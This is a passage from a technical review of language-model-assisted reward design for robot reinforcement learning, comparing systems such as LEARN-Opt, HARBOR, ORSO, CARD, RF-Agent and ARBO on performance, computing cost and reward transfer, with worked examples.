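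Voting helps if the analysers make different mistakes. If each one independently picked the right candidate 70% of the time, at least two of the three would be right 78% of the time. But the same model writes all three from the same description, so a misreading could affect them all. Cardenoso and Caarls tested the vote on 150 stored sets of candidates. The vote agreed with their own metrics more often when they added analysers, with no significant gain beyond three. It agreed less often when each analyser used more metrics.

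### Ten runs on five tasks

In the main experiment, Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt ten times on each of five tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model. They then trained new policies on each final reward, using four random seeds not used in the search, and scored the policies with metrics they had written themselves. The table shows the results on those seeds. The last column is for a version of LEARN-Opt that used the human-written metrics during the search instead of its own.

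| Task and measure | Original reward | Best of ten runs | Average run | Average run with human metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: forward speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 8.07 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: forward speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 5.42 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with drawer open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
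| Cart-pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 3.40 | 5.59 | 6.88 |

The best of the ten LEARN-Opt runs beat the simulator's original reward on every task except the humanoid, but the average run did worse than the original on all five tasks. Someone who ran LEARN-Opt once on the ant should expect a speed nearer to 5.30 than to 8.07. Eureka's average run in these experiments also did worse than the original on every task.

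The best-of-ten results also depended on a human metric. LEARN-Opt's analysers choose between candidates within a run, but Cardenoso and Caarls used their own metrics to pick the best of the ten runs, based on the same seeds that the table reports. They did not test whether the analysers could pick the best run. A user without a metric would therefore have no proven way to tell the run that reached 8.07 from an average one.

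Restoring the human metrics raised the average ant run to the level of the original reward. It also cut the standard deviation across runs from 2.50 to 0.41, though the best single run was slower (7.49). The average quadcopter run also improved a lot. The humanoid and the cabinet barely changed, and the cart-pole got worse. A human metric is still worth having on some tasks, mainly because it makes a bad run less likely.

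Cardenoso and Caarls call the results on new seeds "generalization performance". A new seed changes the random numbers used in training, but not the robot, the physics or the task. These results are therefore not evidence that a reward works in a changed environment, which is meaning (b). Some rewards did not carry over well even to new seeds. In the average cabinet run, the drawer was open for 36% of steps on the seed used in the search and 15% on the new ones.

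The claim to work without source code also needs qualifying, because Cardenoso and Caarls prepared the system descriptions themselves, adapting public documentation and adding information from the simulator's source code. In two of these descriptions, they had already defined success in English instead of code. The cabinet description counts the drawer as open when its joint passes 0.35, the threshold in their own metric. The cart-pole description defines upright as an angle of zero, the target in that task's metric.

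Writing such descriptions takes care. The humanoid's description gives the number of observations as 36, the correct number for the ant, but then lists 75. This error probably doesn't explain the weak humanoid result, since Eureka, which read the source code instead, averaged only 3.99. But Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that the language models depend heavily on the quality of the information they receive.

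### The reward is one part of the environment

LEARN-Opt still needs a simulated environment in which learning is possible. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024) argues that making such environments is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning on many robot tasks, and that research on automation has focused too narrowly on rewards.

They separate two kinds of work. Modelling means putting the robot and the objects into the simulator in their default positions. Shaping means changing that environment so that a policy can learn in it. The reward is one thing to shape, and engineers also shape these parts of the environment:

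- **Observations.** Engineers select, convert and scale a few useful quantities instead of giving the policy everything in the simulator.
- **Actions.** The policy may set target positions for the joints and leave it to a controller to work out the motor forces.
- **Starting states.** If a program places dishes in a dishwasher at random, most of them will overlap, so engineers find tricks for each task, such as dropping objects from a height.
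- **Curricula.** A robot that has to run fast may learn better if training starts with slow speeds.
- **Early endings.** Stopping an attempt when the robot falls saves training time on hopeless situations.

The reward design problem from the first section then becomes a special case of a larger one. Let $E$ be the unshaped environment, $f$ a set of changes to it, and $\mathcal{A}(f(E))$ the policy that the learning algorithm produces in the changed environment. The goal is to find

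$$f^* = \arg\max_f F\big(\mathcal{A}(f(E))\big),$$

where $F$ still measures performance in the original environment. Reward design is the case in which $f$ can change only the reward.

Park and colleagues took three standard benchmark tasks and removed one piece of human shaping at a time. On the humanoid task, the reward mattered much less than the observations, actions and early episode endings. The score with full shaping was 7,554. It was 5,237 with a sparse reward, 705 without early endings, 67 when the policy had to control the raw motor forces, and 0 when it received the simulator's entire state. On a task with a robot hand, the sparse reward brought the score down to zero, but so did removing either early endings or varied starting states.

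The human shaping helped in some cases but not all. The robot hand scored more than three times as high when it trained with a single goal instead of the benchmark's varied ones. Park and colleagues also write that ending episodes early significantly improved training on all three tasks, but in their results the four-legged robot did about as well without early endings (−43) as with them (−45).

Eureka was then used on other parts of the four-legged robot's environment, since observations and actions are code too. The human design scored 0.973. Replacing one part of it with Eureka's design gave a score of 0.986 for the reward, 0.967 for the observations and 0.982 for the actions. The score fell to 0.196 when Eureka designed both the reward and the observations, and to 0.536 when it designed both the reward and the actions. When Eureka had to design all three, GPT-4 failed to produce working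 code.

Generating rewards and observations together is harder partly because both must work in the same candidate. Suppose one in five proposed rewards works, and so does one in five proposed sets of observations. A batch of 16 candidates then has a 97% chance of containing a working reward, but only a 48% chance of containing a candidate in which both parts work. The parts also depend on each other, because a reward that works with one set of observations may fail with another.

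Improving one part at a time does not solve this. Park and colleagues tried it on three tasks, always with the human design among the options, and found that the search could get stuck at settings where no single change helped. Reaching the best design would have required changing two to four parts at once.

The Eureka experiment covers one robot and a 2024 version of GPT-4, so it shows little about what current models can do. The results from removing human shaping are harder to dismiss because they do not depend on any language model. They suggest that some of Eureka's success came from environments that people had already made easy to learn in. Park and colleagues also leave out the work of defining the task, which they assume someone has already done.

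### What agents have taken over since

By 2026, coding agents were doing much of the environment work that Park and colleagues wanted to automate. In *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents install the simulator's software, build the task, and design the observations, actions, resets and endings. They also write the reward, vary the physics and tune the learning algorithm. After each stage, the system runs checks, for example that random actions move the arm as commanded. If an agent cannot repair a failure after several attempts, the system asks the user for help.

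The user still supplies the objects for the scene, the success metric and a description of the desired behaviour. Li and colleagues had the agents build four manipulation tasks in each of four simulators. In IsaacLab, the trained policies succeeded at least 88.5% of the time on every task. In MJLab, the agents struggled to find stable physics settings, and a robot hand that had to grasp objects never succeeded.

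HARBOR also relies on expertise that people wrote down in advance. Li and colleagues compared it with Eureka on the IsaacLab tasks, giving both the same language model, amount of time and finished environment. On stacking three cubes, HARBOR's policies succeeded 88.5% of the time and Eureka's never did. Li and colleagues attribute this to HARBOR's stock of human advice, which led it to write a reward in stages, each starting only when the previous one was complete. In a separate test on pushing a cube, they removed the advice along with the templates and reference material. The reward-writing stage then succeeded in two of ten attempts, down from nine.

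The HARBOR paper states that HARBOR reduces engineering effort, but its efficiency figures compare HARBOR with a language-model agent that lacks HARBOR's support structure, not with a human engineer. The figures measure computer time and cost, not the hours people worked.

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim et al., 2026) deals more directly with how the parts depend on each other. Agents in its system, ARPG, design the learning problem in a fixed order: the objective first, then the variables, then the constraints, and finally the states, actions and reward. Each agent works from the decisions already made and rates its confidence in its own work. A low rating triggers a review against a checklist before the next stage begins. In the paper's experiments, this produced working policies more often than asking a language model for everything at once. The user has to provide a description that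 includes the success criteria, and a file describing a robot that already works in the simulator.

Other systems automate the curriculum. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent generates training scenes for navigation and adjusts their difficulty to the learner's performance. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes a language model that writes new environments as code and makes them harder by removing resources the learner has relied on.

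Real robots add more manual work, because someone normally has to put the objects back after every attempt and judge whether it succeeded. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote programs for both jobs. To build a program that checks whether a zip tie is fastened, people recorded a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and set targets for accuracy and speed. An agent then wrote a program that uses two camera views to test whether the strap passes through the head of the tie. People also assessed the programs before the agents began improving policies on their own. Here people show what success looks like instead of defining it in words or code, which may be easier when they can readily see success but struggle to express it in numbers.

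The table shows who does each job in three of these systems.

| Input | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | HARBOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator and models of objects | Person | Person | Person |
| Observations, actions and resets | Person | Person | Agents |
| Task description | Person | Person, with a detailed account of the system | Person |
| Task metric | Person | Language model | Person |
| Training settings | Person | Person | Agents |

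### Supervising the search or describing the task

The review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* is sceptical of these savings. It argues that if researchers keep rewriting prompts, watching videos and throwing out implausible candidates, their effort has moved from writing rewards to supervising the system that writes them. The review recommends counting this work, together with task descriptions, demonstrations and preference labels, as human effort the method requires, and notes that papers report such effort inconsistently. For Eureka, for example, researchers divided the pen-spinning task into two stages by hand, and Cardenoso and Caarls picked out LEARN-Opt's best runs with their own metrics.

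The usual reply is that the remaining work requires less expertise. Ma and colleagues regard choosing the variables for a reward as mostly common sense, and the search does the harder job of combining them. The failed Lunar Lander rewards support this, since the practitioners already had the right variables and only had to find the weights. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly says that non-expert users can write the comments given to Text2Reward, though researchers wrote them in the published experiments.

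The reply is convincing about writing the description, because a person who knows the cabinet can explain when its drawer counts as open without knowing how discounted rewards add up over an episode. It is less convincing about checking the result. Eureka's spin penalty was largest just above the threshold and almost vanished at high speed. It came with a sensible explanation and a higher score, so only someone who could read the formula would have noticed the problem. None of these studies tested whether people without reinforcement-learning experience could get a working policy from its system.

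How much work is left also depends on whether the task is the first in its environment. For the tenth task in a simulator that already works, a person may only need to write a few sentences and a short metric, then watch some videos. Automated reward design probably removes most of the expert work in that case, because most of the remaining work was trial and error. For the first task with a new robot, someone still has to provide the simulator and the models of the robot and its surroundings, and Eureka and LEARN-Opt also need a person to design the observations, actions and resets.

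## How much computing does the search use, and can it be cut?

Eureka and its successors try many more reward functions than a human designer would, and they train a policy for nearly every one. Papers often compare methods by how fast a policy learns with the selected reward, which leaves out the training used to find it.

### The full bill

*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* divides the total cost into four parts:

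$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{FM}} + C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{policy}} + C_{\text{human}}$$

$C_{\text{FM}}$ stands for the resources used to call the language model, $C_{\text{search}}$ for those used to generate and test candidate rewards, and $C_{\text{policy}}$ for those used to train the final policy on the winning reward. $C_{\text{human}}$ covers the descriptions, metrics and checks that people still provide. The review recommends reporting all four and counting each training run only once.

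In the example, a generated reward beats a handwritten one after 100,000 steps of training. But the search first tried 20 candidate rewards for 10,000 steps each, so the total is 20 × 10,000 + 100,000 = 300,000 steps. A physical robot that takes ten steps a second would need more than eight hours for the search and training together, compared with less than three for the training alone.

Eureka uses far more computing. It tests up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 candidate rewards per task, and each one whose code runs gets a complete training run instead of a short trial. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later search method, gives the standard length of a run on the two-handed benchmark as 100 million steps. At that length, Eureka's search would take up to 40 billion steps, while training once with the reward it finds would take 100 million. Even at a sixtieth of a second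 per step, a physical pair of hands would need 21 years to carry out 40 billion steps.

Papers that compare their methods with Eureka often report that it uses 80 candidates, which is the number for one search. The main results of Ma and colleagues use the best of five searches, so those results required 400 candidates.

Li, Tan and Wang (2026), a different group from the one that built HARBOR, timed the training of individual candidates in *Beyond Scripted Search*, using a machine with four high-end graphics cards. A run took about an hour on average across ten two-handed tasks. The averages for individual tasks ranged from 23 minutes for putting an object in a bucket to 134 minutes for the kettle. At about an hour each, 400 candidates take nearly 17 days if they run one after another. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but uses just as much computing.

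The language model costs much less than training the candidates. Gao and colleagues report model fees of 18 cents for an 80-candidate Eureka search on the ant task. Training the candidates for tasks of this kind took an average of nine hours on four graphics cards. Even at ten cents per card per hour, that would cost $3.60, or 20 times the model fees. Saving training runs therefore matters much more than saving tokens, the units of text that developers charge for.

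### What did the expert's reward cost?

Comparing 400 training runs with one overstates the extra computing that automation needs, because people also used trial runs to write their rewards, and nobody counted those. Booth and colleagues' survey found that trial and error was the norm for designing rewards. A benchmark's published reward is the last of several drafts, and its designers did not publish the failed ones. Tuning the learning algorithm's settings to suit the human rewards also took training runs.

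This reply narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it. An engineer who trained 20 drafts over two weeks would still have used only a twentieth as many runs as Eureka. The engineer would also have spent much more working time, so the comparison depends on the relative price of labor and computing.

Suppose a search saves $h$ hours of expert work on each task, at a price of $w$ per hour, but needs $N$ more training runs than the expert would, at a price of $c$ each. If the system costs $S$ to set up, it has paid for itself after $n$ tasks when

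$$n\,(wh - cN) > S .$$

The table uses invented figures. By hand, a task takes 20 hours of work and ten training runs. With a search, it takes three hours of work and one training run per candidate. An hour of expert time costs 100 dollars.

| Price of one run (dollars) | By hand | 400 candidates | 128 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,010 | 700 | 428 | 320 |
| 10 | 2,100 | 4,300 | 1,580 | 500 |
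| 20 | 2,200 | 8,300 | 2,860 | 700 |

If setup costs 4,000 dollars, a search with 128 candidates pays for itself on the third task at one dollar per run and on the eighth at ten dollars per run. At 20 dollars per run, it loses 660 dollars on every task, but cutting the search to 20 candidates makes it profitable again.

Setup work can be spread across many tasks, but most current systems start the search from scratch on each new one. Handling many tasks therefore requires either searches that use less computing or a way to reuse parts of old rewards.

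### Stopping weak candidates early

Many candidates are clearly failing long before their training ends. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) divides training into small slices and keeps a separate, partly trained policy for each candidate. In each slice, it picks a candidate, trains that candidate's policy for a hundredth of a normal run, and measures the policy with the task metric before picking again.

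Suppose there are 16 candidates and enough computing for five complete runs. A search that trains each candidate to the end can try only five of them. ORSO divides the same computing into 500 slices, so it could give every candidate ten slices, 160 in total, and use the other 340 on the most promising ones.

Early results can mislead. A robot may improve quickly with one reward and then stall, but start slowly with another and end up performing better. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machine while losing as little as possible on the others. Zhang and colleagues compared five rules for picking the next candidate. The best on average, D³RB, estimates each candidate's accumulated shortfall from the best possible result and keeps these shortfalls roughly equal. A poor candidate builds up a shortfall quickly, so it soon stops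 getting slices of training. Rules that mostly favor the current leader did worse, but still clearly beat training every candidate to the end.

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six Isaac Gym tasks, with rewards written by GPT-4 and budgets of 5, 10 and 15 complete training runs. At the largest budget, its average task score was 56% higher than that of a search that trained each candidate fully. With 10 or more runs, it also beat the human rewards on average. The paper also reports that ORSO needs up to eight times less computing, based on estimated training times. The full-training search needed up to eight graphics cards to reach human-level results as quickly as ORSO did on one. The budgets tested are small compared with the 80 runs of a single Eureka search, and ORSO's advantage could be smaller when there is enough computing to train every candidate.

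Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on ORSO's losses, but the proof assumes that the best candidate's total score so far is never lower than that of another candidate with the same amount of training. This excludes a candidate that starts slowly and later overtakes the others, which is the case that makes early stopping risky. The experiments are more reassuring. With 96 candidates for the ant and a budget of 15 runs, D³RB consistently found a good reward, while the greedier rules did not beat the human reward on average.

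### Rejecting a reward without training on it

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that rejects some candidate rewards without training a policy on them. CARD trains a policy on GPT-4's first reward and saves a set of successful and failed attempts. When GPT-4 revises the reward, CARD runs the new code on these attempts, which takes very little computing. The new reward should score the successes above the failures. If it does so less than 80% of the time, CARD skips the training run and gives GPT-4 the details of the comparison.

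CARD compares successful and failed attempts by their average reward per step, not their total, because successful attempts often end early and have less time to collect reward. A bad reward can pass this test. Suppose opening the cabinet takes 50 steps at 0.6 per step, while an arm that hovers by the handle collects 0.4 per step for 200 steps. The success has the higher average, so the reward passes. But training maximises the discounted sum, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 24 for opening the cabinet and 35 for hovering, so a policy trained on this reward would learn to hover. The test also needs at least one success to compare with the failures, so it cannot help on a task where the first policy never succeeds.

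CARD's rewards roughly matched or beat the expert rewards on ten of 12 manipulation tasks from MetaWorld and ManiSkill2. It used an average of 14,182 tokens per task, compared with 662,883 for Eureka. Most of this saving comes from making fewer model calls. CARD made three, one to write the reward and two to revise it, while the Eureka search in this comparison made 96. The test can therefore save at most two training runs per task, while stopping after two revisions saves many more. Sun and colleagues found that a third revision helped on two of the harder tasks but made the results considerably worse on two others, pressing a handle from the side and turning a tap.

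In *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026), a language model writes several versions of each reward term, and the system compares their wording and meaning. If the versions differ a lot, the system treats the term as uncertain and rewrites it. With this check, the system needed 20% fewer training iterations to reach the same performance. However, agreement is weak evidence that a term is correct, because the model may make the same mistake about a variable in every version.

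### Giving the search less to find

A search needs fewer attempts if the language model has less to get wrong. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (2024) describes ProgressCounts, in which the language model writes only a progress function, a measure of how far the agent has got with the task. For the cabinet, this might be the gripper's distance from the handle and then the angle of the door. A fixed procedure divides progress into bins and gives the agent a larger bonus for reaching bins it has visited less often, so the language model has no reward weights to balance.

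ProgressCounts needs four candidates, compared with 80 for one Eureka search, but it doesn't always use less computing. On a hard task in which two hands throw and catch objects, the researchers trained four policies for two billion steps each. The total, eight billion steps, is the same as for 80 Eureka candidates at 100 million each. When the four policies trained for only 100 million steps each, their success rate was nearly zero, as it was for all the other rewards in the comparison. On a task like this, having fewer candidates lets each one train for longer within the same total.

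R\* separates the structure of a reward from its weights. As *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes it, R\* evolves the structure out of modules, then has a language model act as a critic and adjusts the weights to match the critic's preferences. A standard way to do this, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a critic prefers behaviour $a$ to behaviour $b$ as

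$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}} .$$

The system looks for weights that make the critics' actual choices as likely as possible. This needs only arithmetic on recorded behaviour, so the system can compare many sets of weights without training a policy on each. However, the critics' judgement limits how good the weights can be.

Mo also tunes the numbers separately, with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the score and uses it to choose which settings to try next. On the Isaac Gym tasks, this converged 35% faster than having the language model choose the numbers. The method tunes each reward term on its own before combining them, so it could miss interactions like the one between effort and opening the door in the cabinet example.

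### Reusing old experience

LaRes, which the same review describes, reduces the amount of new data each candidate reward function needs. The states and actions recorded from a simulated robot arm stay valid under any reward function, because changing the reward doesn't change the physics. LaRes therefore recalculates the rewards in its stored data whenever the language model writes a new reward function. Training with a new candidate can then use the data from all the earlier ones and start from an existing policy instead of a random one.

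This only works with learning algorithms that can use old data. PPO, which Eureka and most of the other systems here use, learns from actions the current policy has just taken, so it cannot simply reuse old ones. The recalculation is also essential, because without it the agent would learn from a mixture of old and new rewards that matches neither goal.

### Searching a tree

Eureka keeps only the best candidate of each round, but Gao and colleagues keep every candidate in a tree, where each branch is a series of revisions. Their system, RF-Agent, decides which branch to extend by giving each one a score:

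$$\text{score} = \bar{Q} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + v\right)$$

$\bar{Q}$ measures the results on that branch, scaled from 0 to 1. $N$ is the number of visits to the branch during the search, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the point where the branch begins, and $v$ is the language model's rating of how promising the reward is. The number $\lambda$ starts at 0.4 and shrinks as the search goes on.

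Suppose a parent node has been visited 24 times. One of its branches has $\bar{Q} = 1$ after 20 visits, another has 0.6 after two, and the model rates them equally. At $\lambda = 0.4$, their scores without the ratings are 1.23 and 1.32, so RF-Agent explores the weaker branch. Late in the search, at $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are 1.06 and 0.78, so it returns to the stronger branch.

The language model then writes eight new rewards. Four change the structure or weights of the current one, two combine it with other high-scoring rewards, one draws on the history of the branch, and one has to be as different as possible.

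Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka on seven Isaac Gym tasks, giving each method 80 candidates. They used two OpenAI models, the small GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-4o. The table shows average scores, normalised so that the human reward scores 1. The last two columns exclude the cabinet task because its extreme scores distort the average.

| Language model | Eureka, all tasks | RF-Agent, all tasks | Eureka, no cabinet | RF-Agent, no cabinet |
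|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 1.70 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.68 | 1.19 | 1.34 |

RF-Agent is ahead in every comparison, but if the cabinet is excluded, its lead shrinks from 0.42 to 0.15 with the better model. Giving Eureka the better model helped about as much as replacing Eureka with tree search.

RF-Agent also did better than Eureka on two new ant tasks, which Gao and colleagues invented so that the model's training data could not include rewards for them. In one, the ant had to run to a checkpoint and return, and RF-Agent's success rate was 82%, compared with 52% for Eureka.

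Gao and colleagues gave each method 512 candidates on ten of the two-handed tasks, using only GPT-4o-mini. RF-Agent again did best, but its search took an average of 40 hours per task on four graphics cards. They acknowledge that RF-Agent does not reduce the need for repeated training. It finds better rewards with the same number of training runs, so it saves computing only if the user stops the search sooner.

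### An agent that reads the whole history

ARBO, the system in *Beyond Scripted Search*, gives the language model the entire record of the search. Li and colleagues argue that existing methods waste most of this information because a fixed rule decides which past candidates the model sees. In logs of a tree-style search on seven two-handed tasks, they found that 77% of the 684 candidate rewards neither improved on the best score so far nor appeared in a later prompt. A failed reward can show the model what to avoid, though some of these were surely bad enough to ignore. Later prompts never included their code, their error messages or how their terms had changed during training.

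In ARBO, the language model works as an agent with a folder of files and ordinary programming tools. One file records the code, score, training curves and any error message for every candidate reward. The agent can read this file, but only the program that trains the policies can add to it. A second file holds the agent's notes on why rewards failed and what to try next. In each round, the agent chooses what to look up, writes new candidates and updates its notes. It cannot start a training run or change the task metric.

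A fixed schedule partly controls the agent's search. For the first five rounds, the agent tries a new approach each time. After that, it refines the best reward so far. If 20 rounds in a row bring no improvement, it explores new approaches again for up to five rounds.

Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five other search methods in four domains: two-handed manipulation, walking robots, traffic lights and a power grid. Every method used the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7, and the same number of candidates, 72 for the walking robots and 128 in the other domains. The other methods included REvolve, which evolves new rewards from a population of earlier ones, and ShinkaEvolve, a general system for evolving programs. The table gives success rates on the ten two-handed tasks.

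| Method | Average of ten tasks | Put object in bucket | Stack blocks | Close door | Input tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBO | 0.918 | 0.984 | 0.812 | 1.000 | 176,961 |
| Eureka | 0.792 | 0.527 | 0.529 | 0.972 | 3,919 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.741 | 0.330 | 0.917 | 0.775 | 19,242 |
| RF-Agent | 0.707 | 0.366 | 0.170 | 0.484 | 10,783 |
| REvolve | 0.655 | 0.510 | 0.323 | 0.606 | 3,940 |
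| R\* | 0.640 | 0.339 | 0.352 | 0.580 | 3,391 |

After 64 candidates, ARBO had already passed the final scores of the other five methods, so it could have matched them with half the training. The paper's headline gain of 29.9% is over their average. Over Eureka, the best of them, the gain is 16%, and nearly 60% of that lead comes from two tasks, putting an object in a bucket and stacking blocks.

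ARBO uses far more text than Eureka because its agent keeps rereading its files. At the token prices that Gao and colleagues quote, 128 candidates would cost about 20 dollars in model fees with ARBO and 1.40 dollars with Eureka. The extra cost is worthwhile if ARBO saves 64 training runs of about an hour each.

These scores are probably somewhat too high for every method. Each is the best result among up to 128 candidates, measured on the same random seed that the search used to choose it. The comparison also seems to use one search per method and task, and repeated searches can give quite different results, as they did in the ten LEARN-Opt runs. R\* had no public code, so Li and colleagues wrote their own version, which may perform worse than the original.

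### Where reading the history helped

The largest relative gain came on the power grid task, where a policy has to keep a small simulated grid running for four weeks by switching lines and adjusting generators. The score is 100 for ideal operation, 80 for a safe reference solution, 0 for doing nothing and −100 for an immediate blackout. Policies trained with ARBO's reward scored highest and completed the most test scenarios out of 16. Those trained with ShinkaEvolve's reward completed a few, and those trained with the other four methods' rewards completed none.

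Li and colleagues report a gain of 192.8% over the average of the other methods. That percentage is hard to interpret because zero on this scale means doing as well as taking no action, and a low average makes any lead look large. They call the 16 scenarios "held-out", and the policies did not train on them, but the search used scores on them to choose its rewards. The number of completed scenarios is better evidence that ARBO found something the other methods had missed, though it doesn't show how the policy would do on new scenarios.

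The other two domains showed less benefit. With the walking robots, ARBO was ahead early on, but the other methods later closed most of the gap. With the traffic lights, where the policy gets feedback on delays at every step, all the methods ended with similar results, and ARBO's final gain was slightly below the others' average.

Li and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary coding agent would do as well. They gave OpenAI's Codex the same tasks, language model and number of candidates, but none of ARBO's files or schedule. Codex matched ARBO on traffic lights but missed most of ARBO's gain on the power grid, as did a version of ARBO that only refined its best reward and never explored. On hard tasks, then, an agent with programming tools also needed something to make it abandon an unpromising approach.

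The framework also does not make up for a weak language model. With MiniMax-Text-01, which does not reason step by step before it answers, ARBO used up its candidates on most tasks without finding a reward that beat the reference. A compressed version of Qwen3-32B, small enough to run on the researchers' own machine, also did poorly, especially on manipulation, even though it is a reasoning model.

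### Why did Eureka beat RF-Agent this time?

In the tests by Li and colleagues, Eureka averaged 0.792 and RF-Agent 0.707, whereas Gao and colleagues had found RF-Agent ahead on the same ten tasks. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, Eureka reached less than half the success rate of the human reward on putting an object in a bucket, stacking blocks and unscrewing a bottle cap, while RF-Agent matched or slightly beat the human reward. Li and colleagues found that Eureka beat RF-Agent on all three.

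One likely reason is the language model, since Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and Li and colleagues used a newer reasoning model. RF-Agent's menu of revisions and its self-ratings guide the model through steps that a stronger model may take without help. This would fit the Isaac Gym results, where RF-Agent's lead shrank with the better model.

The budgets also favoured Eureka. Gao and colleagues gave it 512 candidates in batches of 16, and Li and colleagues gave it 128 in batches of four, so it had 32 rounds of revision in both studies. RF-Agent wrote eight candidates at a time in both, so its rounds fell from about 64 in Gao's study to 16 in Li's. A tree search has to visit its branches repeatedly to estimate which are worth extending, and 16 rounds allow few repeat visits.

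Luck could also explain much of the reversal. Almost all of the difference between the averages comes from two tasks, closing the door and stacking blocks, and a single bad search on each would have been enough to cause it. On the other eight tasks, Eureka averaged 0.803 and RF-Agent 0.802.

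## Does a reward made for one environment work in another, or on a real robot?

A search over hundreds of candidate rewards would be easier to justify if engineers could reuse the best one. If the cabinet's door got heavier or its handle changed, they would retrain the policy with the same reward code, which would take one training run instead of up to 400. This is meaning (b) of "generalises", and the experiments described so far barely test it. Eureka, RF-Agent and ARBO all ran a new search for each task, and Cardenoso and Caarls changed only the random seed.

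### Why a reward can outlast a policy

A trained policy is fitted to one environment. If it learned how hard to pull one particular door, the same motor commands may fail on a stiffer one. A reward for opening the door doesn't specify motor commands, so it stays correct as long as the goal stays the same, and retraining with it can find movements that open the stiffer door.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared reusing a reward with reusing a policy on a simulated four-legged ant. Their method inferred a reward that would explain the behaviour of an expert ant running forward. They then shrank and disabled two of the ant's front legs. A policy that had imitated the expert almost perfectly on four legs now scored −58.8 and did not move forward. A new policy, trained on the damaged ant with the inferred reward, scored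 130.3. It turned the ant to face forward and crawled on the hind legs, which no expert had demonstrated. The inferred reward therefore transferred much better than the old policy, though still well short of the 315.5 achieved by training with the true reward.

This worked only when the inferred reward depended on the ant's state alone. When the reward could also depend on the ant's actions, the new policy did not move forward either. A small example shows how a reward can be right in one environment and wrong in another.

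### A corridor with a locked door

An agent stands in a corridor, four steps from the door of the room it has to reach. It receives a reward of 10 for entering the room, which ends the episode. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step toward the door, with no penalty for stepping back. The discount factor is 0.9.

With the door open, the agent collects four bonuses and enters the room on the fourth step:

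$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + 10 \times 0.9^3 = 10.73.$$

It could also exploit the missing charge by walking up to the door and then stepping back and forth forever. It would earn three bonuses on the way and then one every second step:

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + 0.9^6 + \dots = 6.16.$$

Walking through the door is better, so training produces the right behaviour and the designer has no reason to suspect the reward.

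Now someone locks the door. The room has another entrance, 12 steps from the starting cell, and every step of that detour leads away from the locked door. The old policy fails because it still leads to the locked door. Retraining with the old reward doesn't help, because the detour earns no bonuses and reaches the room on the twelfth step, for a return of $10 \times 0.9^{11} = 3.14$, while hovering still earns 6.16. Even collecting the three bonuses before taking the detour would earn only 4.38. In this corridor, hovering earns more than any detour of six steps or more.

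Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move. Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps to the door, and zero in the room. The first step toward the door earns $0.9 \times (-3) + 4 = 1.3$, and stepping back from the cell beside the door earns $-0.8$. The discounted shaping terms add up to 4 along any path from the starting cell, whether the agent enters the room, takes the detour or hovers forever.

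| Reward | Door open: walk through | Door locked: take the detour | Hover at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room only | 7.29 | 3.14 | 0.00 |
| Room and bonus for each step | 10.73 | 3.14 | **6.16** |
| Room and potential-based shaping | 11.29 | 7.14 | 4.00 |

Each entry in the last row is the entry in the first row plus 4, so the order of the behaviours cannot change. The bold figure marks the one case in which hovering scores higher than the detour. Learning may still be slow because the potential leads the agent toward the locked door, and an untrained agent will probably spend a long time there before it tries the detour.

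The generated rewards described so far look more like the bonus than the potential. Eureka's reward for turning an object, for example, gives a bonus at every step for being close to the target orientation. Such a reward can be correct in the simulator it was developed in and still allow an equivalent of the hovering strategy, which becomes the best option only after something else gets harder.

### Separating the reward from the dynamics

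Potential-based shaping survives the locked door only if the reward uses the cell the agent really ends up in. Fu and colleagues point out that many inferred rewards have no access to this. They see a state and an action, so they have to assume where the action leads:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the next state under the dynamics the reward came from. If the dynamics change, the terms no longer cancel. In the corridor, the action "step forward" beside the door used to lead into the room, so its reward would be $0 + 1 = 1$. With the door locked, the agent could push against it forever and receive 1 each time without moving. Its total would be 10.56, compared with 7.14 for the detour.

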